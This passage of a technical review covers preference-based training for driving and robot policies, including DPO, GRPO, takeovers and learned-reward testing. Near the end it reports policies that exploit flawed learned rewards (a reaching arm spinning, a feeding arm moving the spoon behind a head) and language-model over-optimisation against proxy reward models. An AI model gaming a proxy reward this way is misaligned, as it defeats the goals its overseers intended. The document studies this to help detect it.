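The two ways of passing the cyclist have returns of 7 for the close pass and 7.8 for the wide one. If the reference policy chooses the wide pass 40 per cent of the time, the best policy chooses it 42 per cent of the time with β = 10, 60 per cent with β = 1, and more than 99.9 per cent with β = 0.1. A path that the reference policy never chooses keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward, so the penalty also preserves gaps in what the car learned by imitation.

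Only the ratio r/β matters, so if the scale of the learned reward doubles, the same β restrains the policy half as much.

### From the objective to DPO

The formula for r also gives a way to train without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so for two paths in the same scene the term β·log Z(x) cancels. If y_w is the preferred path and y_l the other, the chance of preferring y_w is

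P = σ(β·[log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))]),

where σ is the logistic function. The DPO loss is −log P, summed over the pairs. The policy's own probabilities have taken the place of the reward model, and training only has to adjust them until they predict the answers.

Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred path a probability of 0.10 and the other path 0.20. After some training, both have a probability of 0.15. With β = 1, the margin inside σ is

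log(0.15/0.10) − log(0.15/0.20) = log 1.5 − log 0.75 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69,

and the modelled preference is 2/3. The loss on this pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.41. The car is now equally likely to choose either path, yet the model puts the preference at two to one, because it counts the change from the reference policy and not the probabilities themselves.

With β = 0.1, the same change would give a modelled preference of only 52 per cent. To reach 2/3, the odds between the two paths would have to go from 1:2 to 512:1. A small β therefore lets the policy change a lot, as it does in the penalised objective.

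The loss can stay the same while probability shifts to paths that nobody compared, which is a weakness for driving because some of those paths might leave the road. If the probabilities of the two compared paths both fell to 0.05, the margin would still be ln 2 and the loss would not change. But their combined probability would fall from 0.30 to 0.10, and the other 0.20 would go to paths that nobody compared.

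The penalty can also fail to restrain the policy. Most driving datasets have only one answer per pair, and the loss on that answer keeps falling as the margin grows, so training will push the rejected path's probability towards zero unless someone stops it. β mainly affects how fast this happens.

### Scoring each path against its group

Reinforcement learning has to judge a path's reward relative to the scene, because a score of 6 may be excellent in a blocked junction but poor on an empty road. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the expected reward, and compares each path's reward with that prediction. *IRL-VLA* (Jiang, Heng and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving policy with PPO. Its reward model, fitted by inverse reinforcement learning, scored plans without a heavy simulator.

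Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the critic. The policy proposes G paths for the same scene, and each path receives an *advantage*

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If four paths have rewards of 10, 8, 8 and 4, their advantages are 1.15, 0.23, 0.23 and −1.61. Training raises the probability of the first three and lowers that of the fourth. Let ρ_i be the path's probability under the new policy divided by its probability when the policy proposed it. The objective for one scene, as Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *AutoVLA*, write it, is the group average of

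min(ρ_i·A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_i) − β·KL.

The clip function stops a single batch from changing the policy too much. With ε = 0.2, raising a good path's probability by more than 20 per cent does not increase the objective further.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make small reward differences affect the policy as much as large ones. Rewards of 7.9, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so a difference of 0.2 points affects the policy about as much as a difference of 6. If the reward comes from human ratings, much of that small difference may be noise. If all the paths have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the scene.

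### Two rewards on Waymo's benchmark

*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings as directly as any driving project so far. The team first trained a three-billion-parameter vision-language model to drive on 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of rare scenes from Waymo. They then applied GRPO to the 479 validation scenes that Waymo's raters had graded. The policy proposed eight paths per scene, and each path's reward was its Rater Feedback Score (RFS) plus a small reward for correct formatting. This GRPO training took 12 hours on four processors.

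AutoVLA also fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model with GRPO on Waymo's validation scenes. Because ratings were scarce, Zhou and colleagues rewarded the model for staying close to the recorded path, measured by average displacement error (ADE). People did not judge those paths, and Waymo's own software was driving in some of the recordings.

| | Poutine | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | Human ratings | Recorded paths |
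| Driving data before GRPO | CoVLA (Japan), Waymo | nuPlan, nuScenes, Waymo |
| Test RFS before GRPO | 7.91 | 7.447 |
| Test RFS after GRPO | 7.986 | 7.557 |
| Gain | 0.08 | 0.11 |

According to the scores the two teams report, Poutine gained slightly less from reinforcement learning than AutoVLA did. Poutine led by 0.46 points before reinforcement learning and by 0.43 after. This contradicts Xu and colleagues, who say that Poutine gained much more, mainly because of the reward. They cite the two systems as evidence that reinforcement learning works best when the reward matches the measure used for testing.

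The comparison can't show that ADE is the better reward either. AutoVLA started with a lower score, so it had more room to improve, and its reward also discouraged long written reasoning. A fair test would train the same starting policy on both rewards. Most of the gap came from earlier training. Leaving out the Japanese driving data lowered Poutine's score on the validation scenes by 0.17 points, about twice what the human ratings later added on the test.

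The RFS floor of 4 is also a drawback in a training reward. If all eight plans in a group are far from every rated path, they all score 4 and the scene provides no training signal. This is most likely to happen in the scenes where the policy performs worst.

A strong policy may gain nothing from a small number of ratings. Seo and Joa fine-tuned the path-generating part of a newer model on up to 120 scenes, using RFS as the reward. The model's score on 358 other scenes fell from 8.236 to 8.191.

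### Training an aggressive style

*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents TrajHF, a system intended to change a car's driving style. The team, from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and research groups including Tsinghua University, first tried labelling scenes by hand but found this inefficient. It then sorted driver takeovers into six classes, such as "too conservative", and used them to write rules or train models that find scenes where style matters. Other rules picked the moment a manoeuvre began, and people checked a random sample.

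The result was 4,489 clips of aggressive driving, of which 3,835 were used for training. The reward is higher the closer a planned path is to the path the human drove, weighting the average distance and the distance at the end equally. The preference comes entirely from the choice of clips, since nobody compared two paths to produce this reward.

TrajHF's policy is a diffusion model that turns random noise into a path in ten denoising steps. Li and colleagues treated each step as an action and gave the reward after the last one. They trained the policy using GRPO with eight paths per scene, and added a loss that keeps it likely to produce the paths the original policy would have produced. For comparison, they fine-tuned the original policy on the same clips by ordinary imitation learning.

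| | Ordinary scenes, mean error | Ordinary scenes, best path | Aggressive scenes, mean error | Aggressive scenes, best path | Judged as good or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.04 | 0.37 | 1.49 | 0.77 | |
| Imitation | 1.23 | 0.69 | 1.25 | 0.73 | 65% |
| GRPO | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 75% |

(The errors are average distances from the human's path, over all the paths the policy proposed or for the closest one.)

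Imitating the aggressive clips made the policy worse in ordinary scenes, while GRPO lowered the policy's mean error in both kinds of scene. But GRPO also made the proposed paths more alike. In ordinary scenes, the distance between the human's path and the closest proposed path rose from 0.37 to 0.58 metres.

Five professional annotators compared paths from the old and new policies in 199 scenes, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better fitted the aggressive style. In the last column, ties count as successes, so an unchanged policy would score 100 per cent. GRPO's 75 per cent means only that the annotators chose the old policy a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues also selected scenes in which the old policy clearly missed the style, and they did not assess whether passengers would enjoy the ride.

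### Pairs made by rules

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, use DPO, but no rater judged any of their pairs. Their policy chooses from a fixed list of paths that they made by clustering human drives. They first trained it to match a target in which each path's probability is proportional to

(similarity to the human path)^w₁ × (PDM score)^w₂.

The DPO stage then samples several paths from the policy in each scene. The path with the highest target probability is the preferred one. For the rejected path, Shang and colleagues choose the low-PDM-score path closest to the human's, or alternatively the one closest to the preferred path, because using the worst path would make the pair too easy. In the cyclist example, the pair might be a wide pass and an almost identical pass that clips the handlebar. Imitation barely distinguishes the two, because both are close to the recording.

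The policy scored 88.8 on NAVSIM before DPO and 90.0 after it. The best earlier imitation method with the same size of image network scored 88.1, so DPO contributed 1.2 points of the 1.9-point lead. The gain shows that a policy can learn to satisfy a formula from preference pairs, but it isn't evidence about people's preferences, because the PDM score was used both to label the pairs and to evaluate the policy.

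Most possible paths never enter a pair, so training misses information that a formula could supply with little computation. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a method that needs only separate good and bad examples. It keeps the quarter of the policy's paths closest to the human's. Those with a combined score above 0.55 count as good and those below 0.37 as bad (the thresholds are −0.6 and −1.0 on a logarithmic scale). The rest help set the point from which the method measures gains and losses. These labels also come from rules and recordings.

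### Preferences about other road users

A policy trained in simulation also depends on how the simulated traffic behaves. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (2023), Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues collected human judgements of how realistic simulated traffic looked and used them to adjust existing traffic models. This was an early use of human preferences about whole scenes rather than a single car.

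People take much longer to judge a scene with twenty moving vehicles than to judge one path. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models* (Tian and Goel, 2025) avoids human labelling by ranking the model's own simulated scenes, using recorded traffic as the standard. An earlier approach treated every generated scene as worse than every recording, so it gave no information about which generated scenes were better than others. Tian and Goel report that a model with one million parameters became comparable in realism to much larger models trained by imitation.

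Preferring realistic driving is different from preferring good driving. If drivers in a city often pass cyclists too closely, realistic simulated traffic should do so too. A team that reused a model trained for realism to plan its own car's path would be teaching the car to make the same mistakes.

### Choosing among plans in the car

Selecting among paths at run time leaves the policy unchanged. The policy proposes several paths, a scorer rates them, and the car follows the highest-rated one. If a policy proposes a good path only 10 per cent of the time, six independent proposals have a 47 per cent chance of including at least one good path.

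Reinforcement learning with the PDM score as the reward raised AutoVLA's NAVSIM score from 80.5 to 89.1. Choosing the best of six plans raised it to 92.1, but that test used an oracle scorer with access to each plan's true score, which no car has. In *DriveReward*, a learned judge gained only 0.2 of the 2.7 points that perfect selection would have added.

TrajHF's score of 94.0 on NAVSIM also depends on selecting from 100 candidate paths. The policy in that test had no preference training, so the score doesn't measure the value of human feedback.

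The two approaches can conflict, because selection needs varied proposals and GRPO made TrajHF's more alike. Planning time also limits selection. AutoVLA takes about one second to produce a plan without written reasoning and over ten seconds with it, so proposing several plans in traffic would require faster hardware or a smaller model.

### Learning from takeovers

When a safety driver takes over, the recording shows two responses to the same situation, the policy's and the driver's. If the policy was holding its speed behind a cyclist and the driver braked, braking is the preferred action and holding speed is the rejected one. This produces a preference pair without anyone having to watch clips afterwards. Yang and colleagues describe a system called TakeAD that builds preference pairs from takeovers and uses them to improve an imitation-trained policy.

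*Human as AI Mentor* (2024) trains the policy from human takeovers without a hand-written reward. Its method, HAIM-DRL, lets the policy explore while a person watches and steps in when the driving becomes dangerous. The algorithm uses these interventions to assign higher values to what the person did than to what the policy was about to do. It is also designed to limit how often the person intervenes and how much the car disturbs surrounding traffic.

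A takeover normally corrects the policy only at the moment it happens. If the person brakes for a cyclist, for example, the policy gets no training data on what to do two metres closer. Cai, Peng and Zhou address this in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025). Their algorithm predicts where the car would have gone without the takeover and assumes that the person's correction would still have been right over the next L steps. It then trains the policy on a preference for that correction at each predicted position.

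A larger L covers more of the risky positions but makes more of the labels wrong. Suppose the person steers left to give the cyclist room. Half a second further along the predicted path, steering left is probably still right. After three seconds, the car might be alongside an oncoming lorry, and the same correction would be a dangerous label.

Takeovers also become rarer as the car improves. At one per 1,000 kilometres, a team has to drive a million kilometres to collect 1,000 of them. Takeovers are most useful early on, or in a simulator where the team can start every drive in a difficult situation.

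### When some labels are wrong

Mislabeled pairs do more damage late in training than early on. DPO weights each pair's update in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the policy gives to the recorded answer. Suppose 100 similar pairs have the same right answer, but ten are mislabeled, and the policy already gives the right answer a probability of 0.95. The 90 correct pairs have a total weight of 90 × 0.05 = 4.5, while the ten mislabeled pairs have a total weight of 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 in the opposite direction. The policy therefore gets worse until the probability of the right answer falls to 0.9, where the two totals are equal.

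That outcome is tolerable because the policy still favours the right path. A large network may do worse by using details such as a parked van or the colour of the sky to tell the 100 scenes apart, then learning the wrong answer in the ten scenes labelled with it. The loss then falls on every pair, so the policy appears to be improving.

Teams can reduce this risk by stopping early, by testing on pairs that two raters labelled the same way, or by limiting how much any one pair can influence training. *RoDiF* (2026) fine-tunes diffusion policies on partly corrupted human feedback. Such policies need special treatment because ordinary DPO requires the probability of a finished path, which a diffusion model does not directly provide. This problem affects cars as well as other robots, since TrajHF and several other driving planners are diffusion models.

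### Adding fixed rules

Hardly any projects rely on preferences alone to prevent crashes. Teams usually keep rules for outcomes that a program can check, such as collisions, and use preferences for matters such as how long to wait.

One way to combine learned preferences with crash avoidance is to add a crash penalty to the learned reward. If learned scores for ordinary paths differ by at most 6 points, a penalty above 600 ensures that no preference can outweigh one extra percentage point of crash risk. Ruling out an extra risk of one in a million would take a penalty above 6 million, and the policy might then not drive at all. Hand-written rewards have the same dilemma, and learning from preferences does not remove it.

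A large penalty also interferes with GRPO. Suppose three safe paths have learned rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and a fourth crashes and scores −100. The advantages of the safe paths are 0.55, 0.58 and 0.60, so training hardly distinguishes between them. Without the crashing path in the group, they would be −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A team can avoid this by computing the advantages for safety and preference separately, or by ranking only the safe paths by preference.

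Multiplying the scores, as DriveRL's reward does, makes it harder for a good style score to offset a poor safety score. Shang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both combine imitation and safety this way. They use a weighted sum of the scores' logarithms, which equals the logarithm of a product in which each score is raised to the power of its weight.

The strictest option is to discard every path that breaks a rule and use the learned preferences to choose among the rest. This is simple and easy to check, but the rules have to be right in every scene. Xu and colleagues point out that a car may reasonably drive partly off the road to avoid an emergency, even though the PDM score penalizes this heavily. This option also needs a fallback for scenes in which every path breaks a rule.

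Designers choose the weights by hand or by trial and error, which can produce surprising results. Zhou and colleagues gave the penalty for long reasoning a weight of 0.3 so that the driving reward would dominate. On the Waymo scenes, their driving reward is (2 − ADE)/10, so reducing ADE by one metre adds 0.1 points. If their formula counts length in tokens, the policy could gain the same 0.1 points by dropping a 700-token explanation. By comparison, reinforcement learning improved the policy's ADE by only 0.16 metres. A team can convert every weight into an exchange rate like this in a few minutes, then ask raters about the trades that look doubtful.

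### Signs of instability and drift

Preference training can go wrong even while its loss or reward is improving. Chen and colleagues say that preference optimization alone is prone to instability and to drifting from the original policy's behaviour. They add a second loss that trains the policy on the rule-based reward of every candidate path, so paths outside the preference data still affect the result.

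When training with DPO, the most useful warning sign is a fall in the probability of both the preferred and the rejected paths, because it means the policy is moving towards paths that nobody has judged. Something similar may have happened in *VL-DPO*, where training only on a VLM's preference pairs raised the RFS but moved the plans about 0.7 metres further from the best human-rated paths.

A team using GRPO should monitor how varied the proposals are. Li and colleagues measured this variety at different values of α, the weight of the loss that keeps TrajHF close to its original policy.

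| α | Mean error, aggressive scenes | Error of the closest path | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.180 | 0.749 | 0.360 |
| 0.01 | 1.135 | 0.812 | 0.337 |
| 0.001 | 1.124 | 0.876 | 0.255 |
| 0 | 1.130 | 0.913 | 0.249 |

Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 produced most of the reduction in mean error and reduced diversity only slightly. Lowering it further to 0.001 cut the error by only another 0.01 metres and reduced diversity by about a quarter. Li and colleagues used 0.001 for their main results, but a team that planned to choose among several paths at run time would do better with 0.01.

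The divergence penalty in Poutine and AutoVLA was also light, with β = 0.04 in both. For a sampled path whose probability has doubled since the start, the penalty in AutoVLA is about 0.008, while advantages are typically around 1. A penalty this small hardly slows a single update, so it can't replace a limit on the number of steps.

Deciding when to stop training requires a measure that the training does not optimise. In *Gen-Drive*, the score on a separate test began to fall after 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues kept the version of TrajHF with the highest reward on validation scenes, which protects against memorising the training scenes but not against faults in the reward itself. Their tests on ordinary scenes are a better safeguard, because they showed that the imitation-trained version, which seemed better on the aggressive clips, had an 18 per cent higher mean error on ordinary ones.

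## What the method has done on other robots

A simulated robot can fall over thousands of times without hurting anyone, and a second or two of video usually shows whether it is walking. Researchers have therefore tested the whole procedure, from collecting comparisons to training a policy, more thoroughly on walking robots, robot arms and video games than on cars.

### The experiments of 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a one-legged robot hop forwards. Each task came with a reward function, which they hid from the learning algorithm and used only to measure the results. For most tasks, contractors read a short description of the task and then compared pairs of 1.5-second clips, taking 3 to 5 seconds per answer.

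With 700 answers, the policies nearly matched those trained on the true reward. That many answers take less than an hour to give and cover about 35 minutes of robot motion. Depending on the task, human answers were anywhere from half as useful to just as useful as those from a program that always picked the clip with more reward. But each human result comes from a single training run, while the others are averages of five runs.

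On some tasks, people's answers worked better than the true reward. In the driving game Enduro, a policy that starts out driving at random has difficulty overtaking, so it learns little from the game's score. The raters also favoured clips in which the car only made progress towards overtaking. This in effect shaped the reward without anyone writing a formula, and it gave the policy something to improve on. In the game Qbert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

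For the hopping robot, Christiano and colleagues told the contractors to prefer the clip in which it moved further to the right, and to use its height to break near-ties, rather than follow their own tastes. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a rule from people's answers, which is easier than learning how much room they think a car should give a cyclist. Christiano and colleagues also removed the tasks' penalties for large motor forces, because the contractors couldn't see force in a clip.

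The instructions also told contractors to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later found that a similar question, about immediate outcomes, moves people's answers towards the summed-reward model. The contractors' answers may therefore have fitted the Bradley–Terry model better than those of people who are just asked which drive they prefer.

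In the best-known result, the one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time. Christiano and colleagues thought it unclear how anyone would write a reward for this, but *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used a hand-written one as a baseline and credited it to them. The backflip shows that an hour of comparing clips can replace the work of writing a reward by hand.

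### Exploring first and reusing experience

An untrained policy moves at random, so the first questions ask people to choose between two clips of aimless twitching. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, had the robot explore for 10,000 steps before they asked anything. During this phase, the reward for reaching a state s is

r = log ‖s − sₖ‖,

where sₖ is the k-th closest of the states the robot has already visited. Unfamiliar positions earn more, so the robot learns to move in varied ways and raters get clips that differ clearly. A car could explore like this only in a simulator, since its unfamiliar positions include the ditch.

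PEBBLE also learns more from each step of simulation. The algorithms used in 2017 learned only from fresh experience, because every change to the reward model makes older rewards wrong. PEBBLE stores all past steps and recalculates their rewards whenever the model changes. If the model first gives 2 points for hopping on one leg and later answers reduce this to −1, PEBBLE changes the reward for every stored hop to −1, and the policy can learn from those hops without another simulation.

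On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched training on the true reward with 1,400 comparisons. A version of the 2017 method didn't match its own true-reward result with 2,100 comparisons. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward on six robot-arm tasks, but it used between 2,500 and 50,000 comparisons. At 3 to 5 seconds each, 50,000 comparisons would take a person 42 to 69 hours.

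In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) reduced the number further by having the reward model label pairs that nobody had judged. They kept a *pseudo-label* only if the model gave one clip a probability above 0.99 of being preferred, or 0.999 on some tasks. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 0.99 corresponds to a lead of 4.6 points. They also made new pairs by taking random pieces of equal length from the two clips in a judged pair and reusing the original answer.

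SURF matched the true reward on four of six robot-arm tasks. On one of the four, opening a window, it did so with 400 comparisons, compared with the 2,500 reported for PEBBLE.

Both techniques carry risks for driving. If the reward model has wrongly learned that people prefer fast passes, its pseudo-labels will repeat that mistake with high confidence. Cutting clips can remove the event that explains a rater's answer. If a rater rejects a drive because the car brushes a cyclist in the last half-second, a piece cut from the first second gets the same label, even though nothing went wrong in it.

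### How much depends on simulated judges

All the measured results for PEBBLE and SURF rely on answers from a program that uses the true reward and never makes a mistake. In *B-Pref*, similar algorithms often did badly when one answer in ten was wrong. The demonstrations with human answers are fewer and less formal.

| Behaviour taught by people | Year | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot doing repeated backflips | 2017 | 900 |
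| Two-legged runner moving forward on one leg | 2017 | 800 |
| Car staying level with others in Enduro | 2017 | 1,300 |
| One-legged robot doing a backflip | 2021 | 50 |
| Cart swinging a pole | 2021 | 50 |
| Four-legged robot waving a front leg | 2021 | 200 |
| Two-legged robot walking on both legs | 2021 | 200 |

The researchers gave all these answers themselves, and the evidence of success is mainly video. The drop from 900 comparisons to 50 for a backflip is impressive, but the researchers may not have required equally good landings in the two studies. The last row is the most relevant to reward design. When Lee and colleagues trained the two-legged robot on the benchmark's hand-written reward, it got the maximum score while using only one leg.

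People may also disagree with a formula because they care about something it doesn't reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips labeled with their total rewards. On some pairs, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect.

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) measures this gap for a drone. A human annotator judged 1,000 pairs of clips, and the researchers compared the answers with those implied by a hand-shaped reward. Leaving out 76 ties, the two agreed on 60.7 per cent of pairs, so a simulated judge using that reward would have contradicted the annotator 363 times. Chance alone would give 50.4 per cent agreement, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.21.

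The policy trained on the human answers nevertheless flew a manoeuvre called a powerloop, both in simulation and on a real drone. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the formula, and the successful flight supports that explanation. Asking the annotator some of the questions again would show how much of the disagreement came from inconsistent answers.

### Tuning an exoskeleton from inside

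The wearer of a walking exoskeleton feels every step, as a passenger feels a car's braking. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) used Atalante, a motorised exoskeleton that lets its wearer walk without crutches. They computed gaits in advance for 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. After each trial, the wearer compared the gait with the previous one and could ask for longer or shorter steps.

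The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over how much the wearer likes each step length. Before each trial it draws one preference curve from this distribution and selects the gait that is best on that curve. It therefore tries step lengths whose appeal is still uncertain, but soon stops offering those the wearer has clearly disliked. Active query selection, by contrast, may offer a bad gait if the wearer's answer would be informative.

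Three able-bodied people completed 20 trials each. They then walked with the gaits the algorithm rated highest, average and lowest, without knowing which was which. All three ranked the gaits in the same order as the algorithm, which had a one in 216 chance of happening with random rankings. The test was fairly easy, though, and doesn't show that the top gait was the best of the 15. The researchers also measured how much energy the wearers used, but could learn nothing about preferences from it.

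A follow-up, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020), adjusted six gait parameters for six able-bodied people who had never worn an exoskeleton. Neither study included people with impaired mobility, the exoskeleton's intended users.

Tucker and her colleagues chose among gaits that engineers had already designed to be stable, rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning. A strange answer could therefore make the wearer uncomfortable but could not produce an entirely new gait. A car could use the same approach for its following distance or cornering speed, with engineers setting the safe range and each passenger making about 20 comparisons.

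### Arms, legs and pavements

Recent work on physical robots often uses interventions instead of questions. In *OHP-RL* (2026), a person physically corrects a robot arm while it learns, and the algorithm treats the corrections as preferences. In one of its three real-world tasks, the arm has to approach a bell's button from above and press it. The person's corrections can specify this approach, which a reward for ringing the bell would not do.

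*From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) is the closest of these studies to driving. It trains wheeled and legged robots to navigate pavements. The researchers collected about two hours of data for each robot and made preference pairs from human interventions. Training on these pairs improved the planned paths, but the reported gains come from open-loop tests.

Two clips from the same policy can look too similar to judge. For four-legged robots, *DAPPER* (2025) instead pairs clips from different policies and favours pairs that people should be able to tell apart. A driving team could do the same by pairing clips from a cautious policy with clips from a hurried one.

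*CRED* (2026) reports a user study that learned rewards for physical tabletop and navigation robots from people's comparisons. The researchers told participants about the trade-offs beforehand, including that driving over grass could use more energy. This gave the researchers a true reward to check against, but it means the study measures how well the method recovers an instruction more than how well it learns people's own preferences. Ni and colleagues tested CoRe on five physical arm tasks, but the labels came from a vision-language model rather than people.

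### Reasons for choosing a path

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated off-road vehicle to reach a goal without hitting fixed obstacles. In each of 350 queries, people chose the better of two paths and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". A small network learned to predict the choices and the reasons. The team then multiplied the network's reward by a weight and added it to a hand-written task reward.

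With a weight of 0.2, the vehicle reached the goal safely on 77.5 per cent of attempts, up from 67.5 per cent with the task reward alone. This is weak evidence of an improvement. The paper describes 30 attempts per method across four scenes, but 30 attempts can't produce either percentage. If it means 30 per scene, successes rose from 81 to 93 out of 120. The margin of error on that 10-point gain is about 11 points even if the attempts were independent, and attempts in the same scene probably weren't.

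Another experiment separated the effect of the reasons from the effect of regularisation, which here penalises large rewards and sudden changes between steps. The last two columns show how often three annotators preferred each policy's paths in blind comparisons.

| Learned reward | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred, weight 0.1 | Preferred, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
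| With reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| With regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| With both | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Comparisons alone did no better than the task reward. Adding reasons raised success by 3 to 7 points, but regularisation raised it more and needs no extra work from raters. With regularisation, adding reasons raised success by 3 points at one weight and lowered it by 8 at the other. The annotators' preferences followed much the same pattern.

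The 77.5 per cent figure isn't in this table. The row with both additions gives 73.3 per cent at the same weight, so two measurements of what seems to be the same method differ by about 4 points. These results are good grounds for a team to regularise its reward model and to try asking people for reasons, but they aren't enough to establish how much the reasons help, and the study included no moving traffic.

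### Which conditions carry over to cars

Fast simulation carries over well to driving, as DriveRL's training showed. Short clips are also enough to judge faults that appear within a second or two, such as jerky steering. Some kinds of success, such as staying in the lane and arriving at the right place, are as easy to see on the road as in a robot lab.

Clips of a competent car would contain almost no failures, far fewer than the clips in these experiments. In one of the 2017 balancing tasks, raters were told to expect many ties because the pendulum would often have fallen in both clips, so the reward model had many failures to learn from. The off-road vehicle still failed on more than a fifth of its attempts with the learned reward, so its results are little evidence of whether the method can improve a policy that fails once in thousands of trips.

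Unlike a window that a robot arm approaches, other road users react to what the car does. A cyclist may brake or swerve when a car pulls out, for example. Human judgements don't make up for unrealistic simulated traffic, because if the simulated cyclist always gives way, pushing past will look safe to the raters too.

The delay between a choice and its consequence may be the hardest difference to deal with. A robot that starts a backflip badly lands badly about a second later, while a car that picks the wrong lane may miss its exit a minute later. If that minute is split into 1.5-second clips, none of the 40 clips shows both the choice and the missed exit. Raters could watch the whole minute, but Christiano and colleagues found that judging time for longer clips grows roughly in proportion to their length. At one minute per answer, 700 comparisons would take nearly 12 hours.

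## Testing whether the learned reward matches what people want

A reward model can predict people's preferences almost perfectly and still produce bad driving. Teams usually test the model on held-out comparisons, which they did not use to fit it. But the held-out clips come from the same policies and roads as the fitting clips, so high accuracy only shows that the model works on the kinds of driving people have already judged. The driving policy is then trained to maximize the model's score, which may lead to driving that no rater saw. If the model overrates some of that driving, the policy is likely to learn it, because training raises the score whether or not the score is accurate.

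### Accurate rewards and failed tasks

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) measured this problem on three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which a program used to label pairs of runs. The researchers fitted a neural network to 52,326 of these comparisons, trained a policy on the fitted reward, and judged the policy by the true one.

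| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On every task, the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher score than the good one, so the training algorithm did not cause the failure. On the reaching task, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the good one 3.4.

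The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the training runs, faster joint movement was associated with slightly higher rewards, so the network mistakenly gave joint speed a small positive weight. Spinning moved the joints far faster than in any of those runs, so even this small weight produced a large score. In the feeding runs, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the network could use the signed distance to the mouth. That distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, and the trained arm moved the spoon behind the person's head.

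The number of comparisons also overstates the amount of data. Exactly 52,326 pairs can be formed from 324 runs, so the network was probably trained on only a few hundred different runs. A driving team that reuses the same clips in many pairs has the same problem.

Tien and colleagues varied the set-up to find what makes reward misidentification more likely:

- Irrelevant inputs made it worse. Removing the joint angles and speeds from the reaching task, where the true reward ignores them, improved the policy drastically.
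- Errors in the answers left test accuracy high while the policies got much worse. One model with 99.5 per cent accuracy on validation pairs led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5 per cent.
- Missing information misled the reward model. When it couldn't observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent, because the arm spilled the food on its way to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food either.
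- Some causes were too complex to learn. Scratching requires contact, movement and limited force all at once, and neither more data nor a larger network was enough. Adding a ready-made input that recorded whether the arm had scratched helped a great deal.

Suppose raters dislike a lane change because it forces the car behind to brake. A front camera doesn't show that car, so a reward model that uses only the front camera learns to associate their dislike with something else.

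A learned reward can be useful even if its accuracy is low. In *DriveReward*, Chen and colleagues built a driving judge that matched only about 81 per cent of collision labels, but training on its scores raised the PDM scores of three driving policies by 1.2 to 1.6 points.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model may also help at first and do harm later. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes this *over-optimisation* from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. In over-optimisation, the policy gets better at earning the learned reward, but that reward no longer matches the true goal. Held-out comparisons can reveal overfitting but not over-optimisation.

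The standard measurements come from research on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) could not afford to ask people about every stage of training, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of written answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models while tracking its score from the gold model.

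The gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R = d(α − β·log d),

and for picking the best of n proposals it followed

R = d(α − β·d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the second formula peaks at a score of 1 when d = 2 and falls back to its starting value by d = 4.

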